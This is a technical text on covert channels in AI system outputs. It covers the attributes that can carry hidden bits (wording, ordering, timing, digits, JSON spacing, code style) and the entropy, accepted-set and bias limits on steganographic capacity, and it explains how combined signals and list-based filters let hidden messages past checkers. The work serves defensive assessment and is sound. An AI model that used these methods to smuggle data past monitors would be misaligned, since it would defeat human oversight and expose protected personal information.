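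A channel that often produces no signal can still leak information. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested six ways an agent's web requests can reveal private information: whether it makes a request, which page it picks, how many requests it makes, their order, their timing, and how much data it fetches. The observer had to work out which of four topics the agent needed. The choice of page produced a signal in 98.7% of trials, and the observer read it correctly 93.8% of the time. The amount of data produced a signal in only 41.5% of trials, partly because agents tend to fetch whole files, but the observer read those signals correctly 62.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

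### A matrix for an AI system

Suppose a company's assistant reads a customer's file that contains a diagnosis. It then writes a letter to an outside recipient, creates a record for a billing contractor in JSON (a text format made of named fields), and makes tool calls, which are requests to other software and websites. An observer also watches the company's encrypted network traffic and can see its size, timing and destination. Neither the observer nor anyone who receives these outputs is allowed to learn the diagnosis.

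The server runs the model and sends its outputs, so an intruder there can alter every row of the table.

| Attribute | What can vary | Who can alter it, besides the server | Who can observe it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Begin" or "start" in the letter, a notes field or a search | Model | Recipient, contractor, websites |
| Invisible characters | Characters that take up no space on the screen | Model | Recipient, contractor and websites, if they get the text electronically |
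| Formatting | Spaces, punctuation and line breaks | Model | Recipient, contractor, websites |
| Digits | Rounding and final decimal places | Model, calculation tools | Recipient, contractor, websites |
| Ordering | Order of list items, JSON fields or tool calls | Model, software that builds the record | Recipient, contractor, websites; network observer for tool calls |
| Length | Size of a letter, record or request | Model | All four |
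| Timing | Delay before an output and gaps between outputs | Model, by writing more or calling more tools | All four |
| Number of messages | One letter or two, repeated searches, or nothing | Model | All four |
| Refusal | Declining the task, or blocking the result | Model, checker | Recipient, contractor |
| Choice of tool | Which program or website the assistant uses | Model | Operator of that tool, network observer |
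| Attached media | Pixels in a chart, tones in a recording | Model, software that makes the file | Recipient |

The indirect reads in Kemmerer's third step add more observers. The network observer cannot read an encrypted letter but can see its length, which can change with the wording, so this observer also belongs in the wording row. The choice of tool can affect how long the letter takes, which exposes that choice to the recipient.

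Each label applies to a particular use of an attribute, so one row may need several labels. For example, the contractor is entitled to know what the customer owes, so the amount is a legal channel, but the choice between writing it as 40.0 and 40.00 is a potential covert channel.

Some rows don't concern the content of a message. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* notes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. A checker can create the same kind of signal if it blocks some letters and the recipient notices. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, bans raw data streams but lists four remaining channels: timing, size, whether a call is made, and the choice among legitimate phrasings or orderings.

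Inspecting the content does little to stop leaks through the parts of the output listed in these rows. When Liang and colleagues tried four existing defences for agents, none made much difference to how well an observer could reconstruct users' questions from the pages the agents chose. They then had the agents fetch pages under a fixed budget that did not depend on the private information, and select from the saved copies afterwards. The observer's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The website cannot see which saved copies the agent selects, but the remaining score shows that some information still leaks.

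### Signals that leak only together

Assessing each row separately can miss a leak completely. Suppose the letter says "begin" or "start" and also asks for two documents, a passport and a bank statement, in either order. The sender picks the verb at random and then sets the order so that the pair gives the diagnosis:

| | Passport first | Bank statement first |
|---|---|---|
| "Begin" | Ill | Healthy |
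| "Start" | Healthy | Ill |

Half of the letters about ill customers say "begin", and half put the passport first. The same is true of letters about healthy customers, so neither signal reveals anything alone, but together they reveal the whole diagnosis. The arithmetic is the same as for the shared key described earlier, except that here the letter contains both parts. An assessor who tested the rows one at a time might label both N and never test them together.

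Browne (1994), in *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*, gives an example with two secret input bits and three public output bits. Any one or two of the outputs are completely random whatever the inputs, so every channel that uses fewer than three has zero capacity. But the inputs change the probability that the three outputs contain an even number of 1s, which ranges from 12.5% to 72%. An observer of all three can receive up to about 0.29 bits each time the system produces them. Browne also proves that for any number of outputs there is a system that leaks only when an observer combines all of them, so testing attributes one at a time or in pairs can miss a channel.

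This affects how an assessor may add up leakage. Gligor suggests summing the separate rates of parallel channels. For the letter, that gives 0 + 0 = 0 bits, but the true leakage is 1 bit. Adding limits based on the number of possible values is safe, because two verbs and two orders make at most four combinations, which can carry no more than log₂ 2 + log₂ 2 = 2 bits. The combinations can also span several letters, or a letter and a web request if their receivers cooperate.

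### Attributes missing from the list

Limiting the listed attributes does not limit any that are missing from the list. Browne considers a set of channels complete if it accounts for everything the output reveals about the secret. The test is whether someone could reproduce the output's behaviour using only those channels, the information the receiver is allowed to have, and random noise unrelated to the secret. A longer list is not necessarily more complete. In Browne's example, an analyst lists many channels, but the set is incomplete because none of them uses the second output. A colleague's shorter list covers all three outputs and is complete.

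The test is hard to apply to an existing system. Analysts may have no easy way to tell whether a list passes, a failed test may not show which channel is missing, and the search might never end. Browne therefore recommends designing systems so that analysts can prove the list complete. The 16 standard letters described earlier come close to meeting this goal. The number of the chosen letter determines all of its text, so the analyst has to add only what can vary outside the text, such as when the company sends the letter and whether it sends it at all.

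The same reasoning favours rules that define the permitted output over rules that remove known carriers, because a filter built from a list of carriers lets through any that the list omits. For example, the reference monitor's table of carriers has 16 entries, including invisible characters, synonyms and ultrasonic tones, but none for the digits of ordinary numbers or the choice of tool.

If a checker accepts a status field only when it matches "approved", "refused" or "pending" byte for byte, the field can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The checker rejects an added invisible character because the text no longer matches, even if nobody knew the character existed.

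This protection covers only what the checker compares. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* divides an agent's output into message text, metadata, tool calls, timing and actions on its environment, and its verifier rejects anything that fails the rules. The paper's limit on leakage includes a declared allowance for channels that the rules do not fully close, and holds only if that allowance is large enough. The 1.58-bit limit on the status field does not count information carried by when the record arrives, how many records there are, or whether one arrives at all.

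## Calculating how much hidden information text can carry

The limit for a status field comes from counting its permitted values, but free text has too many possible outputs to list. Its limit depends on what the sender has to avoid. The raw ceiling applies to a sender who does not care how the text looks and can output any tokens. The entropy ceiling applies to a sender who wants to escape every statistical test, and so has to write with the same probabilities as the model's ordinary output. The accepted-set ceiling applies to a sender who only has to stay within what one particular check accepts. These ceilings can differ by a factor of more than twenty for the same answer, so anyone quoting a capacity figure needs to state which one it is.

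### The raw ceiling

A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can output. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vⁿ possible outputs of n tokens, and by the counting rule given earlier they can carry at most

log₂ Vⁿ = n log₂ V bits.

Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry up to 15 bits. Its successor, Llama 3, has about 128,000, which raises the limit to 17 bits. Letting the sender stop before n tokens adds almost no capacity, because there are far fewer possible outputs shorter than n tokens than outputs of exactly n tokens.

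No encoding can exceed the raw ceiling, but a text that reaches it is a jumble of word fragments from many languages, which a human reader would notice at once. The ceiling therefore matters mainly when no person reads the text, for example when one program passes a model's output straight to another.

### Cachin's measure of detectability

A more careful sender imitates the model's ordinary output. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measures how good the imitation is. The checker sees a text and has to decide between two explanations: either it is ordinary text, with probabilities P_C, or it contains a hidden message, with probabilities P_S. Cachin's measure is the relative entropy between the two distributions,

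D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take the letter in which an honest model writes "begin" 73% of the time and "start" 27%. A sender with a random-looking message who uses each word half the time hides one bit per letter. The relative entropy is

0.73 log₂ (0.73/0.5) + 0.27 log₂ (0.27/0.5) = 0.16 bits.

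This number limits every possible test. If α is the chance that the checker accuses an innocent sender and β the chance that it misses a hidden message, Cachin proves that

α log₂ (α / (1−β)) + (1−α) log₂ ((1−α) / β) ≤ D.

When D is zero, the checker flags hidden messages exactly as often as innocent text, so it does no better than guessing. A checker that never flags innocent text misses a hidden message with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴰ, which is about 90% for a single letter. More letters give the checker more evidence, and in the long run each one lowers the best achievable chance of missing this sender by about 10%.

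Cachin warns that the measure is reliable only if the description of ordinary text is accurate. A string of random bits is perfectly secure by this definition if the innocent traffic also consists of random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange them. P_C therefore has to describe what the checker expects to see, given everything the checker knows, including the prompt.

### The entropy ceiling

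Wang and Moulin (2007), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, study senders for whom D is exactly zero, so that no statistical test can reliably detect the message. This requirement limits the length of the message. Let M be the message, K a key that the sender and receiver share, S the text they exchange and C the model's ordinary text. Then

I(M;S|K) ≤ H(S|K) ≤ H(S) = H(C).

As before, a text cannot carry more information than its entropy, and knowing the key cannot increase that entropy on average. S has the same distribution as C, the model's ordinary output, so it also has the same entropy. A perfect imitator can therefore hide no more bits, on average, than the entropy of C. Rinberg and colleagues state this limit as a rate, dividing the entropy of a whole text by the average text length.

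In the example, a sender who keeps to 73% and 27% can hide at most 0.84 bits per letter instead of 1. The missing 0.16 bits equal the relative entropy calculated above because, as Cachin notes, the entropy of any random choice among N options and its relative entropy to a uniform choice add up to log₂ N. The gap between the raw ceiling and the entropy ceiling therefore measures how far the model's text is from uniformly random tokens.

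Senders can come close to the entropy ceiling both in theory and in practice. Rinberg and colleagues cite a theorem that if secure cryptography exists, then so does a near-optimal scheme that no efficient checker can detect. In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, Pang and Bai (2026) tested a method on three open models of about 7 billion parameters and reached 98% to 99% of the ceiling. Seven earlier methods reached between 40% and 93%. A detector trained on 1,000 altered and 1,000 ordinary texts could not tell the two apart. Pang and Bai assume that the receiver can compute the model's exact probabilities and that the text arrives unchanged, so rewriting the text on the way could lower these rates.

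An assessor should therefore treat the entropy as a rate that a capable sender can reach, and should not subtract anything for the difficulty of encoding.

### Measured entropies

Pang and Bai had each model answer 1,000 instructions taken from real user requests, at temperature 1 and with the full vocabulary. Ordinary sampling gave an entropy of 0.62 bits per token for Llama 3, 0.82 for Mistral v0.3 and 1.56 for Qwen2, so models of similar size can differ by a factor of 2.5 on the same kind of prompt.

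Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *L² · M = C² Large Language Models are Covert Channels*, measured the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a looser task, writing a humorous story in the style of a Shakespeare play. They set the temperature to 1.1 and kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Over about a million tokens, the entropy averaged 1.15 bits per token, compared with a raw maximum of 15 bits.

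Rates are higher still when the model continues text that someone else wrote. In *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 the openings of film reviews and Qwen2.5 the openings of short Chinese comments. They limited the models to the 16, 32 or 128 most probable tokens at each step. With the 128-token limit, the receiver recovered up to 2.66 hidden bits per token intact from Llama 3 and 2.38 from Qwen2.5.

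| Model | Task and settings | Entropy (bits per token) | Hidden bits per token achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | User instructions, temperature 1, full vocabulary | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Mistral v0.3 | Same | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2 | Same | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| Llama 2 | Shakespearean story, temperature 1.1, top 95% of probability | 1.15 | Under 0.5 before a statistical test stopped noticing |
| Llama 3 | Continuing film reviews, temperature 1, top 16 tokens | Not reported | 1.67 |
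| Llama 3 | Same, top 128 tokens | Not reported | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5 | Continuing Chinese comments, temperature 1, top 128 tokens | Not reported | 2.38 |

Two of the achieved rates slightly exceed the entropy listed beside them. This can happen because the entropy was measured on separate, ordinary runs, and a finite batch of texts can be less predictable than average.

Llama 3's text carried about four times as much hidden information when the model continued reviews as when it answered instructions. An instruction constrains the answer more than the first lines of a review constrain the rest, but the two teams may also have used differently trained versions of the model. All these models are small and at least two years old. Anyone assessing a current system therefore needs to measure that system on the prompts it receives.

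### Predictable and unpredictable text

Individual tokens can differ greatly from the averages. After "The capital of France is", a model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris". If one token has a 99% probability and another has 1%, the choice between them has only 0.08 bits of entropy. A sender who picked the unlikely token half the time would hide a full bit per choice but would soon stand out.

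In the Llama 2 experiment, about 40% of the positions had zero entropy because only one token remained after the 95% cut-off. The remaining positions averaged 1.93 bits. Gaure and colleagues discarded the 0.6% of positions that had more than 1,024 possible tokens, which averaged about 7.5 bits, as probable artefacts of incomplete training. An assessor calculating the maximum capacity should keep these positions because a sender can use them, though discarding them may be right for studying ordinary prose. Including them would add about 0.045 bits per token, or 4% of the overall average.

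Random-looking content can carry much more hidden information. A choice among 100 equally likely words carries 6.6 bits, so ten such words carry as much as 108 tokens of Llama 3's answers to instructions. If a user asks for a sample password or a list of random names, the result is supposed to be unpredictable, so the checker has no pattern to compare it with. In a system open to the public, the receiver may be a user who can request such content, so an average over typical prompts understates what an attacker can obtain. The assessor should instead measure the least predictable content that the system will produce.

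### One visible string, several tokenisations

A model assigns log-probabilities to tokens, but the receiver usually sees only the finished text, and different token sequences can produce the same text. Feng and colleagues give the example of "mistrust", which a model can write as one token or as "mis" followed by "trust". The sender cannot use this choice to pass information to a receiver who sees only the text, because both versions look the same.

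Suppose a model writes "mistrust" as one token 30% of the time, as two tokens 20% of the time, and "doubt" the other 50%. The entropy of the token sequences is 1.49 bits. The receiver sees each word half the time, so the entropy of the visible text is only 1 bit. In general,

H(text) = H(tokens) − H(tokens | text),

where the last term is the uncertainty about the tokens that remains after reading the text. The entropy ceiling for a receiver who sees only text is H(text).

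The correction is usually small. When Feng and colleagues ensured that the receiver could decode every message from the visible text alone, the rate was 0% to 6% lower than with hiding bits directly in the tokens. With an older method for solving the same problem, the rate on the film reviews fell by about two thirds, from 2.82 to 0.95 bits per token. Most of that loss came from the method rather than the ambiguity, so testing only that method could overstate how much capacity the ambiguity removes.

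The correction does not apply if the receiver can see where one token ends and the next begins. An interface that returns a list of tokens reveals this, and one that sends the answer token by token may too. In these cases the assessor should use the entropy of the tokens.

### The accepted-set ceiling

Few checkers run every conceivable statistical test. Most apply a fixed rule, and a sender who knows the rule does not need to imitate anything beyond it. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, therefore treat capacity as a property of the channel and the detector together. They define the permissible set as all the signals that a detector lets through. For a channel without noise and a detector that judges each symbol separately, they prove that the capacity is

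log₂ (number of permissible symbols)

per symbol. If a checker accepts any of 16 tokens at a given position, the sender can hide 4 bits there, even if the model would have written one of the 16 tokens 99% of the time.

When a detector judges a whole sequence, the number of sequences it accepts determines the ceiling on hidden information. Harmsen and Pearlman give the example of a detector that rejects any binary string with more 1s than 0s. For strings of 301 symbols, it rejects exactly half of the possible strings, which lowers the ceiling from 301 bits to 300. Even a filter that accepts only one output in a million lowers the ceiling by only about 20 bits, so the share of possible outputs that a filter blocks is a poor guide to the capacity that remains.

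Adding a second check can only shrink the accepted set, and Harmsen and Pearlman prove that the capacity of two checks in sequence is never higher than that of the stricter one. This can fail if something alters the signal between the checks. In their example, one detector rejects signals with a positive average and the other rejects signals with a negative average. Together they would stop almost everything, but a signal can pass both if a step between them reverses its sign. Similarly, if a company checks a letter, has a program rewrite it and then checks it again, the final letter may pass the second check but no longer satisfy the first.

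A checker can also use the model's own probabilities to limit the number of texts it accepts. The total information in a text y is −log₂ P(y), where P(y) is the probability that the model would write it. If the checker rejects every text whose total information exceeds B bits, each accepted text has a probability of at least 2⁻ᴮ. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2ᴮ accepted texts, and the sender can hide at most B bits, whatever the encoding. The checker must calculate the probabilities from a prompt that does not contain the secret. Otherwise the set of accepted texts could change with the secret, and the B-bit limit would no longer be guaranteed.

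This check turns the entropy into an enforceable limit, since B can be set somewhat above the average information in an honest answer. If the checker also knows the seed, it can limit hidden information much more tightly, because only one or a few tokens are acceptable in most positions.

### A limit on how far probabilities may move

Some defences limit how strongly a sender can influence the text rather than which texts may pass. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Silva, Sala and Gabrys (2024) study a sender who can raise any token's probability to at most β times its original value. With β = 2, a token that the honest model would write 10% of the time can appear at most 20% of the time.

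The experiments used OPT-1.3B, a small open model, on news articles. The receiver had only a compressed copy of the model, which gives slightly different probabilities. The sender could still hide 0.25 bits per token without errors at β = 2, 0.5 at β = 2.1 and 0.75 at β = 20. A receiver with no copy of the model got nothing until β reached 5, where the rate was 0.25 bits per token. At β = 15, the rate was 0.40.

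The paper's theoretical maximum depends on the sender sorting the vocabulary into two groups, so it cannot exceed 1 bit per token and does not cover other methods. A limit for every method follows from the guessing formula given earlier. Let p(y) be the honest probability of token y, which does not depend on the secret, and V(X) the attacker's chance of guessing the secret X beforehand. If P(y|x) ≤ β p(y) for every secret x, then

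V(X|Y) = Σᵧ maxₓ P(y|x) P(x) ≤ β V(X) Σᵧ p(y) = β V(X).

One token therefore multiplies the attacker's chance by at most β, so it leaks at most log₂ β bits, and n tokens leak at most n log₂ β bits. The same limit holds for mutual information. At β = 2 the limit is 1 bit per token, four times what Silva and colleagues achieved, and at β = 20 it is 4.3 bits. The limit becomes useful when β is close to 1. If no secret can raise any token's probability by more than 1% (β = 1.01), an answer of 300 tokens leaks at most 4.3 bits.

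Limiting bias does not limit detectability. At β = 2, Silva and colleagues found a relative entropy of about zero, because the shifts for different messages can cancel out. A checker who looked only at the overall frequency of each token would see nothing unusual.

### The square-root law

A sender who lacks an exact copy of the distribution, or cannot follow it exactly, leaves traces that accumulate. According to *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009), the amount such a sender can hide without detection grows only with the square root of the text's length, while the amount a perfect imitator can hide grows in proportion to the length.

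The reason lies in how relative entropy behaves for small changes. Suppose the sender disturbs a share δ of the tokens. For small δ, the relative entropy per token is roughly cδ², where c is a constant that depends on the text and the method. Over n tokens it adds up to cnδ². To keep this total below a fixed amount ε, the sender needs

δ ≤ √(ε / (cn)).

The number of disturbed tokens, nδ, is then at most √(εn/c). A text four times as long can hide twice as many bits, as *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) illustrates. If 300 tokens can safely hide 20 bits, 1,200 tokens can hide 40, and 30,000 tokens can hide 200, rather than the 2,000 expected if capacity grew in proportion to length.

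The 2009 proof assumes that each element of the ordinary content depends on the past only through the element just before it, and that the sender's changes are independent of one another. Language violates the first assumption because a word can depend on something several pages back. Nevertheless, Ker (2017) describes the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect methods in *The square root law of steganography*. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* supports the law with experiments on three real methods.

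Papers disagree somewhat about how widely the square-root law applies. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* calls it valid for any method of hiding, but *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) points out that a sender who controls the cover text can break it and hide an amount proportional to the text's length. The second view is safer for language models, because an intruder on the server has the model's exact probabilities and can imitate them almost perfectly, so the law offers no protection. The law is more relevant to a sender who edits finished text or works from an approximate copy of the model.

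Even where the law holds, the checker benefits only by combining the evidence from all the texts. According to the 2009 paper, the same growth appears whether the sender uses one large object or many separate ones. But if the checker judges each text separately, the sender can hide the same small amount in every one.

In Gaure and colleagues' experiment, the checker knew the model, the prompt and all the settings. To detect hidden information, it compared the information in the chosen tokens with the amount expected, using a million token positions. The test results looked roughly normal only when the sender hid less than 0.5 bits per token, well under half the entropy, and slight irregularities remained at 0.46 bits.

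Detection may also come too late. In Silva and colleagues' test, a sender at β = 2.1 hid 0.5 bits per token at a relative entropy of about 0.0006 bits per token. The relative entropy adds up to 1 bit after roughly 1,700 tokens, when a checker that never makes false accusations would still miss the sender at least half the time. By then the sender has hidden more than 800 bits, enough for three 256-bit keys. The square-root law applies to a sender who must stay hidden indefinitely, and it gives no constant for calculating a cap for a particular text.

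### Estimating entropy from log-probabilities

Many interfaces report a log-probability for each token, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Dividing by −0.693 converts this to bits. A token with probability p contains −log₂ p bits of information, and the average of this quantity over many random draws is the entropy. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Generate many answers to the kinds of prompt the system receives, at its real temperature and with its real restrictions on unlikely tokens.
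2. For each answer, add up −log₂ p over all the tokens, including the marker that ends the text.
3. Average the totals to get the entropy of an answer, and divide by the average length to get bits per token.

Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.98 and 0.1. They contain 0, 0.15, 1, 0.03 and 3.32 bits, a total of 4.5 bits or 0.9 per token. Most of the total comes from the one unlikely token, so a few answers are not enough for a steady estimate. If the interface gives the whole distribution at every step, calculating −Σ p log₂ p for each step gives a steadier one.

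Pang and Bai's paper prints a formula that differs from the standard one by multiplying the information in each chosen token by that token's probability. This would give 0.5 bits for a fair coin toss instead of the correct 1. Their reported rates fit the standard formula, so the error is probably only in the printed formula, but anyone who used it would underestimate the entropy.

Several other mistakes make the figure too low. Some interfaces list only the 20 or so most probable tokens. If those tokens account for 99% of the probability, the missing 1% contributes at least 0.07 bits of entropy per token, or 0.24 bits if it is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000. The larger value is more than a third of the entropy measured for Llama 3. The log-probabilities must also describe the distribution the software samples from after applying the temperature.

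When the secret is in the prompt, the estimate covers a tampered server that picks tokens using the model's honest probabilities, but not a model whose probabilities depend on the secret. At temperature zero, for example, the estimate is zero even if the text leaks the diagnosis. To include this leak, the assessor has to average the probability of each text over all possible files before taking the logarithm.

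### One answer of 300 tokens

Suppose a system based on Llama 3 answers a user's instruction in 300 tokens. The table shows each ceiling for this answer, using the measured entropy of 0.62 bits per token and two possible checks.

| What the sender has to do | Calculation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Output any tokens | 300 × 17 | 5,100 bits |
| Match the model's distribution exactly | 300 × 0.62 | 186 bits |
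| Use only the 16 most probable tokens at each position | 300 × log₂ 16 | 1,200 bits |
| Keep the total information at or below 250 bits | log₂ 2²⁵⁰ | 250 bits |

The tokenisation correction might lower the 186 bits to about 175, if it is as large here as on the film reviews. An assessor who has not measured the correction for this system should leave it out.

The 186-bit limit applies only to a sender who stays perfectly hidden. If nobody tests the outputs, the sender doesn't need to hide and can send up to 5,100 bits. If the only test is the 16-token check, the sender can ignore the probabilities and use all 16 tokens equally often, so the limit is 1,200 bits, more than six times the entropy.

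The entropy is also an average over answers. An unusually unpredictable answer contains more than 186 bits and can hide more, so the figure does not prove that a 256-bit key is safe from a single answer. The check on total information does set a maximum for each answer, but it also rejects honest answers that exceed it. Even so, 250 bits is only 6 short of the full key. An attacker who receives one such answer has up to one chance in 64 of guessing the key, and a second answer can supply the remaining bits.

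## Numbers, code and structured data

An assessor can often count the equally good outputs directly for numbers and data records, unlike for most prose. If N outputs would serve the user equally well, a sender can hide up to log₂ N bits in the choice among them. A rule that allows only one of them, the canonical form, removes this capacity.

*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* applies this idea to network traffic. It focuses on formats whose meaning a standard defines objectively, unlike images, where acceptable quality is a matter of opinion. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a system that reduces all traffic to its "Minimal Requisite Fidelity", a level of precision that users accept but which destroys covert channels. An assessor therefore has to find out how much precision the users need.

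### Digits and rounding

A decimal digit that the user does not need can take ten values, so it carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Suppose an assistant reports a customer's average bill as 41.7264 and the reader needs only 41.73. Any of the 100 values from 41.7250 to 41.7349 rounds to 41.73, so the sender can choose among them to convey 6.64 bits. Ordinary code can remove those bits by rounding the figure to two decimals before anyone outside sees it.

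Rounding works less well on estimates. If the user would accept any forecast from 41.0 to 43.0, a figure with one decimal has 21 acceptable values and carries 4.39 bits. Rounding to whole numbers leaves 41, 42 and 43, or 1.58 bits, and rounding to the nearest ten leaves only 40. But if the acceptable range is 44.0 to 46.0, rounding to the nearest ten leaves both 40 and 50, so one bit remains, because the sender can shift the estimate slightly to either side of the rounding boundary at 45. To remove that bit, the checker has to calculate the number itself or prescribe a method that gives only one result.

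These counts also assume that the checker rejects wrong values. A field that accepts any amount from 0.00 to 999.99 can carry 16.6 bits if nobody compares the amount with the customer's account.

### Order, spacing and fixed schemas

A JSON record with ten named fields means the same whatever order the fields are in. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so the choice of order can carry up to log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits. Spacing can carry more. If each field holds one simple value, the record has 41 parts (braces, names, colons, values and commas) with 40 gaps between them. JSON allows spaces in any gap, so spacing can carry 40 bits even with at most one space per gap.

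*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form that removes both channels. It sorts the field names, deletes the spaces between parts and writes each number in one way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. It keeps the order of items in a list, because that order may have meaning. The order of ten items can therefore still carry 21.8 bits unless another rule sorts them. That rule has to settle every tie. If it sorts payments only by date, two different payments on the same day can still appear in either order.

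The scheme also doesn't change the text inside fields. Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, often allows an accented letter to be written either as one character or as a plain letter followed by an accent. The two forms look the same on screen, but the scheme preserves the difference between them.

A fixed schema (a list of the permitted fields and values) can remove some of the remaining capacity. The table uses one ten-field record as an example. The strict schema has no notes field and allows only one way to write an empty value. The figure for the notes is based on Llama 3's raw maximum of 17 bits per token.

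| What the sender can vary | No rules | Canonical form | Canonical form and strict schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the ten fields | 21.8 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Spaces in 40 gaps | 40 bits | 0 | 0 |
| An empty field, written as null or as empty text | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Priority: low, medium or high, with no rule for choosing | 1.6 bits | 1.6 bits | 1.6 bits |
| Notes of 20 tokens | 340 bits | 340 bits | 0 |
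| **Total** | **404.4 bits** | **342.6 bits** | **1.6 bits** |

The field-order channel closes only if the recipient gets the canonical version. Rundgren and colleagues designed their scheme for digital signatures, and it lets two parties exchange a record in its original form while they sign and verify the canonical one. The signature is then valid for all 3,628,800 field orders, so the channel stays open. The scheme also permits sending the canonical version, which is somewhat harder for people to read because it sorts the fields of an address into "address", "city", "name", "state" and "zip".

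### Choices in source code

Writing a program involves more choices than writing a data record, and each tool for standardising code removes only some of them. A formatter imposes a fixed layout. A renaming tool replaces the programmer's names with v0, v1 and so on. A third tool converts the program into a syntax tree, the structure of operations that a compiler extracts from the text, and then writes new text from the tree.

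| Choice | Formatter | Systematic renaming | Rebuilding from a normalised syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Removes it, except where the tool keeps the author's line breaks | No effect | Removes it |
| Comments | Usually keeps them | No effect | Removes them, if the tree leaves them out |
| Names | No effect | Removes the choice for local names | No effect without renaming |
| Equivalent forms, such as `a < b` and `b > a` | No effect | No effect | Removes only the pairs that its rules cover |
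| Order of independent statements | No effect | No effect | Removes it only if the tool can prove independence and sort |
| Algorithm | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, used some of these choices to hide a model's identity in its Python code. They allowed 2 bits for each variable's naming style, such as num_val or NumVal, and 1 bit wherever the code could use either of two equivalent forms from a list of eight pairs. Files written by GPT-4.1 averaged 109 lines and had room for 92 bits. A formatter removes none of these bits, because they all survive in the syntax tree. Systematic renaming would remove about 65, and always using the same form from each pair would remove the rest.

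The 92 bits cover only four naming styles and eight pairs, so they are not an upper limit. The average file had 32 variables, and a free choice among 1,000 names for each would carry about 320 bits.

Converting code to one standard form can also break a program. `a + b` and `b + a` are equal for numbers but not for text, so a tool needs type information before it can reorder them. Choi and colleagues report that all 1,750 of their altered files still parsed, which is a weaker test than running them.

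Five independent statements can appear in 120 orders, so their order can carry up to 6.9 bits. A tool can remove this information by sorting the statements, but it must first prove that none of them affects another. It must also sort by something that depends on neither the original order nor the original variable names. If it numbers the variables before sorting, the numbers preserve the original order. If it sorts by the original names, the sender can control the order by choosing the names.

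In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested a fairly thorough normaliser on solutions to 257 short Python problems. It deleted comments, documentation and type annotations, renamed local variables, and rebuilt each program from its syntax tree. The five main models' programs passed and failed exactly the same tests as before. When two models had solved the same problem, their programs were identical at most 2% of the time before normalisation and between 7% and 33% of the time after it, depending on the models.

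Most pairs therefore still differed. A trained classifier identified which of two normalised programs came from a given model 93% to 96% of the time when one of the models was GPT-5, and 58% to 83% of the time for other pairs of models. These differences arose without anyone trying to hide information, so a sender who knew the normaliser's rules could probably get more information past it. The normaliser also kept text strings, such as error messages, and the names of functions that other code calls. Four of the 3,084 programs did not parse, so it removed only their comments and documentation. A checker meant to enforce a firm limit should reject such programs instead.

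Renaming identifiers alone can leave a covert channel in code working. In *SynMark*, Xu, Liu and Yin (2026) hid bits in code during generation, renamed every identifier, and still read 82% of the bits correctly with one model and 84% with another. If the errors are independent, each hidden bit still carries about a third of a bit of reliable information.

### Why no tool can merge all equivalent programs

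To remove the choice of algorithm as well, a tool would have to convert every program into a canonical program with the same behaviour, and give two programs the same canonical form whenever they behave alike. No such tool can exist. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A perfect canonical form would make this possible:

1. Take any program P that needs no input.
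2. Write a program A that runs P, discards anything P produces, and then prints 0.
3. Write a program B that only prints 0.
4. Convert A and B into canonical form and compare them.

Suppose a normaliser preserved what every program does and gave all equivalent programs the same canonical form. For any program P, we can build programs A and B that behave alike if P finishes and differently if it runs forever. Comparing their canonical forms would reveal whether P finishes, but Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program. Program equivalence is therefore "undecidable", meaning that no procedure gives the right answer for every pair of programs. A normaliser that never changes what a program does must leave some equivalent programs different, and a sender can encode information by choosing between them.

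Program equivalence is undecidable in general, but restricted kinds of program can have a canonical form. For example, a function that takes one of 256 inputs can be written as a table of 256 results in a fixed order. A company that needs only such a function can ask the model for the table instead of code. A checker can also cap the length of a normalised program and count the possible texts within that limit. This gives an upper bound on the covert channel's capacity without deciding whether any two programs are equivalent.

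Choi and colleagues prove that regenerating a program removes their watermark completely if the new version depends only on how the old one behaves. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because the watermark does not affect the program's behaviour. A language model that rewrites the old code after reading it does not meet the condition, because the old names and structure can influence the new version. The condition holds if the model sees only the task description, but in that case the first program was not needed. The proof also assumes that nothing is hidden in the program's behaviour, for example in its response to an input that no test covers.

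### Tasks with one valid answer

When a task has exactly one valid output, N is 1 and a correct answer carries log₂ 1 = 0 hidden bits. Rewording a task can reduce its valid outputs to one. For example, there are 135 primes between 1,000 and 2,000, so a correct answer to a request for any one of them can carry up to 7.1 hidden bits. Asking instead for the smallest prime above 1,000 removes this capacity, because the only correct answer is 1,009.

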